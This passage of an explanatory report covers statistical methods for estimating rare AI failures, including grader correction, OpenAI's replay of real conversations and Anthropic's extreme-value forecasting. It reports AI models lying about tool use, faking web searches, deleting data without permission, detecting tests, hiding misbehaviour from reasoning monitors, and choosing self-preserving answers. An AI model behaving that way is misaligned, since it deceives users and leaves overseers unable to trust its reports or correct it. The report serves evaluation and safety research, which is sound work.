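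Pinterest measures the grader's error rates on a random subset of each day's sample, which human reviewers check. Error rates from a separate set of test posts could be misleading, because the grader may make more mistakes on popular or high-risk posts. The correction needs average error rates across all views, which can be estimated from the reviewed posts because they come from the same probability sample and can be weighted the same way.

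Suppose a chatbot's grader wrongly flags 5% of the 10,000 high-risk conversations and 0.01% of the other 9.99 million. Its false positive rate across all traffic is then 0.015%. In a sample split equally between the two groups, the unweighted false positive rate is 2.5%, and subtracting that from the measured rate for all traffic would give a negative failure rate.

False positives push the measured rate up, so Pinterest checks sudden rises before accepting them as real. After an alert, the system labels the same posts again, and experts review the flagged posts that contribute most to the estimate. If grader errors caused the rise, the team measures the grader's error rates again, applies the correction and recalculates the estimates for the affected days. The experts usually find that wrongly flagged posts are borderline rather than harmless, so a false rise may still mean that users are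 seeing worse content.

### Regrading every positive

Instead of subtracting an estimate of the false positives, a developer can look for them by sending every flagged conversation to a stronger grader or an expert. If the second grader makes no mistakes,

true rate = confirmed rate / sensitivity of the first grader

The estimate no longer depends on the false positive rate, which was the largest source of error. In the running example, reading 10,009 flagged conversations a day at one minute each would take 21 full-time reviewers. A stronger model could screen the flagged conversations first. If it keeps 95% of the real failures among them and 1% of the false alarms, experts would have to read only about 109 conversations a day, including 8 or 9 of the day's 10 failures.

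Regrading can't recover misses, because nobody looks again at conversations that the first grader passed. Suppose 10 failures occur each day. If the first grader's sensitivity is 20% rather than 90%, experts who read all the flagged conversations will confirm 2 failures a day instead of 9, and they will see no sign of the other 8. A developer who regrades should therefore be wary of sudden falls in the number of confirmed failures as well as sudden rises.

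Regrading flagged conversations cannot correct the estimate when the grader flags none. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. In one batch of 100 test conversations, the automated quality check flagged none, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The Rogan-Gladen correction does not help here either, because a grader that never flags anything gives a measured rate of zero whatever the true rate is.

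The language model grader noted a suspected bug in 125 of the 220 conversations it scored, but its scoring form had no category for most of these problems, and the final pass-or-fail decision did not use its scores. It makes sense to regrade every conversation in which the grader noted a problem, including those it passed.

### When graders share mistakes

A second grader removes a false positive only if it doesn't repeat the first one's mistake. If the two have false positive rates f₁ and f₂, and their mistakes on acceptable conversations have a correlation of ρ, the share that both wrongly flag is

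f₁ × f₂ + ρ × √(f₁ × (1 − f₁) × f₂ × (1 − f₂))

Suppose two graders each have a false positive rate of 0.1% and review the same 10 million conversations a day. If their mistakes are independent, they will agree on about 10 false positives a day. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, they will agree on about 5,000.

Correlations of that size are realistic for language models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two replies. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent graders would. Across the six leading models in the study, errors were about as correlated between companies (0.42 on average) as among three Gemini models (0.40). The average correlation between the leading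 models and small open ones was only 0.07, and adding five small models to the six leading ones raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But a panel of only GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was more accurate, at 93.3%.

The formula for variants of a test case also applies to graders, so n graders whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) independent graders. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine models from seven families were equivalent to about two independent graders by this measure. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labeling, got the equivalent of 2.6 independent votes from 21 graders.

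Kohli's main test used sentence pairs on which people often disagree, so some of the shared mistakes may reflect real ambiguity. None of these studies tested graders on rare, severe failures, where their mistakes could be more or less correlated. Graders might share mistakes because they had similar training, follow the same ambiguous guide or see the same incomplete conversation. Hossain and colleagues could not identify the cause in their tests.

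Agreement between related graders is therefore weak evidence that either is right. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used an OpenAI model to rank 15 models from four companies by how often they misbehaved. They acknowledged that the grader might be "marking its own homework" and repeated the ranking with another OpenAI model. Only 5 of 105 pairs of models changed order. This suggests that the choice of OpenAI grader matters little, but both graders could still favor OpenAI's models.

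Panels can still be useful. In one of Pinterest's policy areas, two of three language models tied for the lowest false positive rate, and a majority vote of all three matched that rate while catching more violations than either of the two. Before relying on another grader, a developer can run it on the first grader's known false positives and count how many it also flags.

### Prediction-powered inference

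Experts can also grade a random sample of all conversations, flagged or not, which provides evidence about misses as well as false positives. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines such a sample with a much larger number of machine labels:

estimated rate = share flagged in the large sample + average of (expert label − machine label) in the expert sample

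Each label is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The first part of the estimate, the grader's average label in the large sample, is precise but biased. The second part, the experts' average label minus the grader's in a smaller random sample, estimates the correction for that bias. Suppose the grader flags 0.12% of 1 million conversations. In a separate random sample of 100,000, it flags 120 and the experts find 22 failures. The second part is (22 − 120)/100,000 = −0.098%, so the estimate is 0.12% − 0.098% = 0.022%.

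Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, show that this estimate is unbiased however bad the grader is, and that in large samples it is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction. On Chatbot Arena votes, a refined version called PPI++ gave intervals about a third as wide as Rogan-Gladen's. But the expert sample has to represent the traffic. Lee and colleagues show that the method becomes biased when the share of failures differs between the two samples, so a developer can use an enriched test set only if they can weight it back to real traffic.

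PPI++ multiplies the machine labels by a weight, where 0 ignores the grader and 1 gives the original method. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, any weight fixed in advance keeps the estimate unbiased, and a well-chosen one makes it at least as precise as the expert labels alone. By a rule of thumb in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the grader reduces the number of expert labels needed by a share equal to the squared correlation between machine and expert labels. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, give a formula for it:

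squared correlation = (sensitivity − false positive rate)² × true rate × (1 − true rate) / (measured rate × (1 − measured rate))

Here is the saving for a grader with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, assuming unlimited machine labels.

| Conversations graded | True failure rate | Measured rate | Expert labels saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All traffic in the running example | 0.0001% | 0.1001% | 0.08% |
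| All traffic in the worked case | 0.022% | 0.12% | 15% |
| Risky conversations only | 1% | 0.999% | 81% |

If the false positive rate among risky conversations is 1%, the grader's saving in expert work on those conversations falls to 42%, which is still worthwhile. Across all traffic in the running example, the grader saves the experts almost no work.

When failures are this rare, the expert sample usually contains none. In the running example, a random sample of 10,000 conversations has only a 1% chance of including a failure. If it includes none, every expert label is 0, and the estimate is the share flagged in the large sample minus the share flagged in the expert sample. That difference is mostly noise and is often negative.

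PPI++ doesn't solve the problem, because it uses the same expert labels to set how much the estimate relies on the grader. If those labels are all 0, they show no relationship with the machine labels, so the grader gets a weight of zero. The estimated failure rate is then zero, and the usual formula gives an uncertainty of zero. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 10,000, which the developer could have calculated without the grader.

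Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove in *No Free Lunch* that PPI++ can be less precise than expert labels alone when there are few expert labels. Even then, the simplest way of calculating its interval always makes it look more precise. One remedy is to choose the weight using half of the expert labels and apply it to the other half, then swap the halves and average the results.

Shen and colleagues instead limit the grader's error rates to a plausible range, which adds a little bias but reduces noise. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe replies, this reduced the squared error by up to about 9%. The reduction reached about 30% when they also divided the cases by the grader's confidence and had few expert labels. They warn that when failures are rare, a mistake about the false positive rate distorts the estimate more than a mistake about sensitivity.

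Experts can find more failures if they concentrate on flagged conversations. Chen and colleagues outline an extension in which the chance that an expert grades a conversation depends on its machine label, and weights correct for the unequal chances. Experts could then read every flagged conversation and a random sample of the rest, which combines regrading with stratified sampling. If they make no mistakes, they get an exact count of the failures that the grader caught. But as with any low-risk group, there could still be many failures among the unflagged conversations even if the sample contains none.

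## Replaying real conversations through an unreleased model

Developers can measure failures in live traffic only after releasing a model. An enriched test set works before release, but its cases don't represent real use. Deployment simulation tries to measure failures before release on cases that do, by replaying the openings of real conversations through the unreleased model. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on the GPT-5 series and compared the results with the models' later behavior in ChatGPT.

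### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. The developer picks user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message and deletes the rest.
2. The unreleased model, or candidate, writes the next reply under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
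4. The developer settles on a grading prompt for each kind of misbehavior, freezes the prompts and grades the new replies. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the developer runs the same frozen prompts on real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecasts.

The fifth step is the method's main attraction because it turns a safety test into a prediction that developers can check and may find to be wrong. They can't check a score on difficult prompts this way.

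The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. GPT-5 graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven were forbidden content, such as unsafe replies about self-harm, and nine were mostly forms of deception, such as lying about the use of a tool. The sample left out business customers, users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, conversations with attachments, and ChatGPT's Temporary Chats. It may therefore underrepresent conversations about suicide, which users may well prefer to have in a temporary chat.

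### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues first tested whether the simulation could predict if a problem would become more or less common. For nine kinds of forbidden content, they could compare its predictions with those from OpenAI's difficult prompts, which had made earlier models misbehave. Three new releases gave 27 comparisons, and the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of them. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of those 13 (92%), and the difficult prompts did in 7 (54%). Across all 27, the simulation was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

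The difficult prompts made six errors in those 13 cases, three of them on extremism. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so they predicted no change each time. These errors are fair to count, since a test that every model passes can't detect a change. But without extremism, the gap is much less impressive, with replayed conversations correct in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7.

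A harder rival is the assumption that nothing will change. For GPT-5.4, the study compared the simulation's forecasts with GPT-5.2's real rates, using this score for each category:

score = −[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N

Here p is the forecast rate, and K is the number of replies flagged among N real ones. A lower score means the real count was less surprising under the forecast. The simulation had the lower score in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, so the study did not support the hypothesis that the simulation would beat the assumption of no change (p-value = 0.66).

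That average depends heavily on a few common faults. The simulation did very well on lying about tools, forecasting 198 cases per 100,000 replies when the real rate was 207, up from 65 for GPT-5.2. It did badly on fabricated facts, forecasting 127 when the real rate was 322 and GPT-5.2's had been 268. Without fabricated facts, the average would have favored the simulation. The score also gives little weight to rare faults, because a twofold error in a rate of 300 per 100,000 counts a hundred times as much as a twofold error in a rate of 3.

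The simulation was closer to the real rate than an assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories where that rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This is encouraging, but the comparison favors the simulation, because assuming no change is always off by at least that factor in those categories. Before release, the developer doesn't know which categories will change this much.

OpenAI reports that the simulation's median error across releases is a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 might appear as 15 or 6.7. For GPT-5.4, reusing the old model's rates gives about the same median error. The simulation therefore seems more useful for warning of large changes than for improving an estimate that was already about right.

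The results for self-harm are sobering. These are the rates of unsafe replies per 100,000:

| New model | Forecast | Real rate | Previous model's real rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.2 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.3 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 5.0 |

A forecast of no change would have been closer every time. For GPT-5.2, the simulated rate was more than 80% lower than the previous model's, while the real rate fell by about 9%. The simulation predicted the direction correctly, so this case counts as one of the 20 successes out of 27.

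The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team filed forecasts before release, then improved its software and filed new ones six weeks later, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The first set did not clearly beat either rival method. The second set clearly beat the forecasts from difficult prompts, but the team later found an error in its calculation for those prompts, and correcting it reduced the advantage (p = 0.047). Because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues don't treat the final result as confirmation.

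### A 21-fold miss

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, down from 11 for GPT-5.2. The real rate was 35.2, or 21 times the forecast. If a forecast of 10 failures a day in the running example were too low by the same factor, the assistant would fail about 210 times a day.

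To find the cause of such errors, the team ran a second replay after release. This time GPT-5.4 continued conversations that users had actually had with GPT-5.4. The error then splits into two factors:

forecast / real rate = (replay rate on old conversations / replay rate on new conversations) × (replay rate on new conversations / real rate)

The first factor reflects changes in what users wrote and in the earlier replies they had received. The second reflects differences between the replay and the real product. If the replay were perfect, replaying a model's own conversations would reproduce its real rate, apart from chance. The two factors can partly cancel each other out. Most of the largest errors came from the second factor, and with a perfect replay environment the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The team suspects that the second factor arose mainly because the replay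 ran the model through different software from the product's, a problem the team has since fixed.

A developer can also look for this problem before release by replaying the current model on its own conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports such a check with GPT-5.5, which found a median error of 1.2-fold for forbidden content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behavior. The system card also compares a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, rather than with the old model's real rate, so that a distortion affecting both models equally cancels out.

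Changes in traffic are harder to control. While a single model was in use, the rate of a given misbehavior often varied more from week to week than between successive models. That suggests replaying the most recent conversations, although OpenAI also changed the model's standing instructions during those weeks, which may explain some of the variation.

OpenAI has already had trouble with the fifth step. It published forecasts for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, but by July it had changed its simulation software so much that it could not fairly compare the forecasts with real rates. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimated that about 56 of every 100,000 GPT-5.5 replies would be marked as potentially violating the harassment policy. The July estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the next series, was 8.6 per 100,000, yet OpenAI found no significant change in harassment between the two models.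 Most of the drop therefore probably came from changes in the measurement. A developer should keep a working copy of the whole measurement system, not just the grading prompts, until it has checked the forecasts.

An accurate forecast doesn't show that the grader is right. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 4 of every 100,000 safe replies and the model never fails. The forecast and the measured rate after release will both be 4 per 100,000, and the method will seem perfectly calibrated. The real rates in the self-harm table are about that low, and the study doesn't give the grader's false positive rate. Comparing the forecast with the measured rate shows that the simulation reproduces what the grader would flag in real use, but the developer has to measure the grader's errors separately.

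### Finding failures nobody was tracking

The audit in the third step matters because a fixed list of categories can only measure known problems. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an automated audit of the simulated replies would have revealed it before release. This hacking was the only significant new kind of misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT traffic from these models.

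This is one success, with a fairly common fault that the team already knew about when it looked. An audit of real conversations for GPT-5.4 found no new kinds of fault, but one success can't establish that the audit is as sensitive as the team's detection threshold assumes. A developer could test that assumption by planting invented faults among the replies and counting how many the audit finds.

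### Replies that depend on tools

A replay is much harder when the model can search the web, edit files or run programs. The files may have changed since the original conversation, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to prevent. In a separate study of about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees, Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

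A judge model then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. Without these aids, it picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With all of them, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

This version of the method has passed one check. A replay of coding tasks suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its employees' use of GPT-5.6 Sol. The next replay, of 54,218 tasks, produced 34 severe flags for GPT-6 Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That difference is very unlikely to be chance, but OpenAI cautions that its employees' coding work is a poor guide to what outside users will experience.

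### Whether models recognize the test

A model that realizes it is in a test may behave better than it would with real users. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a training run in which this awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late version of the model.

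Williams and colleagues measured awareness in three ways, all with GPT-5.2. A separate copy of the model read whole conversations and judged whether each was a test. Automated monitors also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for any thoughts about how someone might grade or oversee it.

| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Traditional tests |
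| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judged to be a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0% to 26.8% |
| Reasoning about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

The traditional tests had obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". The real conversations that the model mistook for tests mostly came from users who were trying out its abilities or wanted help with schoolwork.

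The similarity between the first two columns matters more than the low numbers. Ivanov, who has built tests called LURE on a similar idea, argues that it is acceptable for a model to often suspect a test, as long as it can't tell tests from real use. If the model is equally suspicious in simulation and in real use, its suspicion affects both rates alike and the forecast can still be right.

But a model might still be able to tell real and simulated conversations apart, even though the averages are equal. The copy of GPT-5.2 judged conversations one at a time and relied on crude signs. Real and simulated conversations share everything except the last reply, so those signs were bound to be about equally common in both. A more capable model might notice subtler signs, such as a missing name where OpenAI's software removed personal information, or a tool that responds oddly. In a forum discussion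 of the paper by Williams and colleagues, one commenter says that tool errors and unexpected file changes make models suspect a test, in real use as well as in simulation.

GPT-6 Astra's coding replay gives some reason for concern. OpenAI found signs of test awareness in Astra's reasoning in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. A judge asked to pick the real continuation also did slightly better than chance, choosing Astra's simulated one instead 42.6% of the time. OpenAI considers this second result more informative because the original traffic came from a mix of models.

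How much test awareness distorts the forecast depends on which tasks trigger it. If Astra behaved perfectly in the 9.6% of tasks where it suspected a test, and those tasks were no riskier than the rest, the forecast would be only about 10% too low. If it became suspicious mainly when it had an opportunity to do something seriously wrong, the forecast could be far too low. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. This check covers only suspicions that a model writes down. OpenAI also found that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to reveal misbehavior in it.

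*Deployment Awareness* raises the possibility of a model that recognizes most tests but not all. If a model recognizes 99% of tests and hides its faults in those, the other 1% can still expose it. A common fault would soon show up, but finding a rare one would take a hundred times as many tests as it would if the model recognized none of them.

### Replays with public conversations

Outsiders can't read ChatGPT's logs, but they can run the method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. Its creators gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 in return for permission to publish the chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them through GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when based on recent ChatGPT conversations. In 63.9% of cases, the forecasts were right about which of two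 models would do better, compared with 50% for guessing.

Forecasts based on chats that were two or three years old were surprisingly good, but single forecasts can be far off. In a larger comparison with five OpenAI models, Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehavior most connected with agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished work. About two-thirds of the chats in the WildChat sample had at most two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting, so little of the sample resembles a long task. Even so, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat prompts at about the rate seen in real use.

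Outsiders also can't usually see a model's full reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to detect deception. Hiding the reasoning raised the average error for misaligned behavior from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance. With the two additional models, the average rose from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. But the error for one behavior, concealed uncertainty, roughly tripled. Hiding the reasoning should make little difference for the failures that matter most here, since a grader can usually judge from the reply alone whether it encourages suicide.

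Researchers can also use WildChat to compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll used 10,000 of its prompts to rank 15 models. Eleven of those models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that stages invented conversations to provoke serious misbehavior. The two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. That might mean that ordinary chats reveal how a model will behave when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest a more cautious explanation, that both rankings mostly reflect common faults such as made-up facts.

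The cautious explanation seems more likely for rare, catastrophic failures. If one WildChat conversation in 10,000 were risky, as in the running example, the comparison would have included about one risky conversation per model. The true number may be even lower, because people who know their chats will become public have a reason to avoid sensitive subjects. Williams and colleagues also caution that WildChat may suit OpenAI's models better than others, because its conversations came from users of older OpenAI models.

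### One reply at a time

The simulation replaces only the last reply, so the candidate continues a conversation that an older model helped shape. Suppose a user mentions feeling hopeless, and the old model responds well and persuades them to call a friend. The candidate might have agreed with the user that nothing would improve, and the conversation might have become much darker. A replay that starts after the old model's good reply will miss this failure. Replay can also overstate how often the candidate fails, because a candidate that inherits a conversation full of bad replies may write more of them, even if it would never have written the first.

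OpenAI reports that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve its forecasts in preliminary experiments. That makes sense for faults that occur within a single reply, such as inventing a fact. But the result is weak evidence about harm that builds up gradually, because the graders labeled only the last reply. A replay of old messages also can't show how a user would react to the new model over weeks, or whether they would come to rely on it.

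To test longer exchanges, OpenAI has language models play users in distress and grades every reply. In these tests, the share of unsafe replies about mental health fell from 18% with GPT-5.5 to 0.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol, a drop of 95%. The deployment simulation forecast a drop of only about 40% in real traffic. This difference is unsurprising because OpenAI designed the simulated users to be difficult. For self-harm, the share of unsafe replies barely changed in the tests with simulated users (13.2% and 14.4%), and the deployment simulation also found no significant change. Tests with simulated users can expose a problem that takes twenty messages to develop, but they can't measure how often it occurs in real conversations.

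### Failures too rare to replay

The failure in the running example is too rare for the basic method to detect. It occurs in one in a million conversations, and the study's detection threshold of about 0.003% is roughly 30 times that rate. The gap is wider when failures are counted by reply. If three out of ten replies in each failed conversation are bad, a replay of one random message from each of 700,000 conversations would contain 0.2 failures on average, and four times out of five it would contain none. Williams and colleagues say that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. The chance of including at least one such failure is about 10%.

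To expect 50 failures, the developer would need to replay about 50 million conversations, even if it always replayed the message most likely to provoke a failure. This would take only computing power, but at that scale the grader's false alarms would probably far outnumber the failures again.

As a remedy, Williams and colleagues propose choosing the conversations by stratified sampling. Suppose a risk score places 900 of the day's 1,000 risky conversations among the 10,000 with the highest scores. If the candidate fails in 1% of risky conversations, replaying the riskiest message in each of those 10,000 will produce about nine failures. At that rate, the developer could expect 50 failures from about 56,000 replays instead of 50 million. OpenAI has also announced LASER, a method that uses simple classifiers and reasoning models to find the most valuable conversations for safety tests.

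Skewed sampling has the same weakness here as in live traffic, because the other 100 risky conversations are scattered among 9.99 million that look harmless. In a replay, the score can also use only what came before the candidate's reply, since scoring the replies would mean generating all of them first. It can identify users in danger, but it will miss new failures by the candidate in conversations that look ordinary.

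No method of sampling old conversations can show what people will try once a model has new abilities. Someone who wanted help with a weapon may have given up on the old model after one useless answer, so the logs would not include the dangerous questions they would have asked after a better one. Williams and colleagues accept that even skewed sampling would not be enough in such cases and that developers also need tests aimed directly at these risks.

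## Estimating failures too rare to appear in any sample

Weighted sampling and replay can estimate a failure rate only if some failures appear in the sample. When none do, a tester can make failures artificially common and correct the estimate accordingly, or extrapolate from prompts on which the model came close to failing. Both approaches begin with the chance that the model fails on a particular prompt.

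### Rare prompts and rare replies

A failure can be rare because few people write the prompts that cause it, or because the model seldom gives a harmful reply to prompts that many people write. In the running example, the model fails in about 10 of the day's 1,000 risky conversations. It might always fail in 10 of them and never in the other 990, or it might have a 1% chance of failing in each. If a tester picks one of these conversations at random and draws 100 replies to it, the chance of seeing any failure is 1% in the first case and 63% in the second.

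Both cases fit one formula:

overall failure rate = average of p(x) over all conversations x

where p(x) is the probability that the model's reply in conversation x is a failure. This probability is often small without being zero, because the model picks each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Safety training makes harmful replies less likely but rarely makes them impossible.

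Angell and colleagues found this in all five models to which they put their 313 harmful requests.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, using the most likely next word | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 random replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

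An automated judge labeled the 10,000 replies to each request. If it wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000, 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful answer even if the model never gave one. Olmo's figure was only 17.9%, which suggests that the judge is more accurate than that. Even if all of Olmo's flagged replies were safe, the judge would have wrongly flagged only about one reply in 50,000. Unless it makes more mistakes on the other models' replies, most of the harmful answers it flagged for those models are real.

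### Borrowing failures from a less safe model

Drawing 10,000 replies to every prompt is expensive, and it still reveals little about probabilities far below 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues therefore use importance sampling. They draw replies from an altered version of the model that fails much more often, then weight each reply to undo the effect of the alteration:

estimated failure probability = (1/k) × sum over all k replies of h_i × p_i / q_i

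Here h_i is 1 if reply i is a failure and 0 otherwise. The original model would write that exact reply with probability p_i, and the altered model with probability q_i. The likelihood ratio p_i / q_i serves as a weight, like those on sampled conversations, but it corrects for how the tester obtained the replies.

Suppose the altered model writes 500 replies to a prompt and 100 of them are harmful. If the original model is 2,000 times less likely to write each of those 100, the estimate is

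(1/500) × 100 × (1/2,000) = 1 in 10,000

If the tester had drawn 500 replies from the original model instead, there would have been a 95% chance of finding no failures.

In practice the ratios vary, and a single large one can dominate the estimate. If one of the 100 harmful replies had a ratio of 1/20, that reply alone would double the estimate. The altered model therefore has to fail often but otherwise write much like the original. Angell and colleagues create this model by shifting the original model's internal activity away from refusal and blending the result with the original. A stronger shift produces more failures but also makes the ratios vary more, so they search for a setting that keeps the estimates stable.

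The blending also ensures that the altered model can write anything the original can. Without it, the altered model might never write some harmful replies, and no weighting could include them in the estimate. But even a possible reply can be too unlikely to appear in a few hundred draws. Weakening a model's refusals makes it more likely to answer dangerous questions, but may not make it much more likely to agree with a suicidal user's reasons for dying. A tester would need a different alteration for that kind of failure.

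Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with the share of harmful replies among 10,000 sampled directly, and found that importance sampling was about as accurate with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts, with the largest reduction where the behavior was rarest. But the comparison left out prompts that produced no failures in 10,000 direct replies, which is where the method is most needed. One estimate, for Phi-4, is 5 in a trillion, too low to confirm with any feasible number of direct replies.

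The method requires the model's weights, so outsiders can use it only on open models. Angell and colleagues tested it on single prompts, with models that don't reason at length before they answer.

### Forecasting from the most dangerous prompts

Importance sampling measures one prompt at a time, but testers will not have tried most of the prompts that come up in real use. In *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* (2025), Jones and colleagues at Anthropic estimate the risk from untried prompts by extrapolating from the most dangerous prompts in a test set. They call the probability that a prompt produces the behavior in question its elicitation probability. Even if the model has replied safely to every test prompt, some of those prompts will have higher elicitation probabilities than others, and the highest ones give an idea of how high the probability would be for the worst prompt in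 a larger set.

The argument comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood. Averages of many independent numbers tend toward a normal distribution, whatever distribution the numbers came from. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent numbers also tends toward one of a few standard distributions. Anthropic assumes that one of these, the Gumbel distribution, applies after this transformation of the elicitation probability p:

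score = −ln(−ln p)

In that case, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score is close to a straight line at the high end:

ln(share of prompts scoring above s) ≈ a × s + b

where a is negative. The highest of n scores is roughly the score that one prompt in n exceeds. Setting the share to 1/n and solving for the score gives the forecast:

highest score among n prompts ≈ −(ln n + b) / a

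To fit the line, the tester takes the ten highest scores in the test set and estimates what share of prompts exceeds each one. For the highest of 1,000 scores, the estimate is 1 in 1,001. An ordinary least-squares regression gives the line's parameters, a and b. The tester then extends the line to the number of prompts expected in real use and converts the score at that point back into a probability.

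Under this model, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability by the same factor. Suppose a developer uses a day's 1,000 risky conversations to test for a failure rarer than those in the running example, such as openly encouraging suicide. One conversation in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 10,000, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1 in 1,000. Written as a power of ten, the probability has gone from an exponent of −4 to −3, which is a quarter smaller in size. The forecast is that the exponent will shrink by a quarter again with each further tenfold increase in conversations.

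| Risky conversations | Time to accumulate them | Highest elicitation probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 2.4 hours | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 1 day | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 10 days | 0.6% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 100 days | 2.1% (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 years | 5.4% (forecast) |

The same line also forecasts the share of prompts above any chosen danger level, and the chance of at least one failure when the model replies once to each of n prompts:

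1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_n)

This chance can be high even if no single prompt is dangerous.

Anthropic's main tests covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A Claude model wrote 100,000 prompts about each, and Anthropic used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were off by a factor of 50 on average (1.7 orders of magnitude). A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, was off by a factor of 250. When Anthropic extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all the tests, 34% of its forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

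When Anthropic used 1,000 test prompts, its forecasts of the chance of at least one failure were off by a factor of 20 on average. Forecasts of how many prompts would exceed a danger level were better, with average errors of a factor of 6 to 7.

These tests mostly measured the probability that the model would write one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little computing, but a model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller test, Anthropic drew at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 prompts and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. The forecasts correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%. Angell and colleagues suggest measuring elicitation probabilities with importance sampling, which would avoid both the fixed sentence and much of the computing.

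Anthropic also tested whether Claude would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. According to Anthropic's summary, the average error in the forecast probability was 0.05, against 0.12 for the simpler method. But these averages include questions on which some test prompts had already made the bad answer the more likely one. On the other questions, where a developer would need a forecast, the advantage was much smaller, with an average error of 0.14 against 0.18 for the simpler method.

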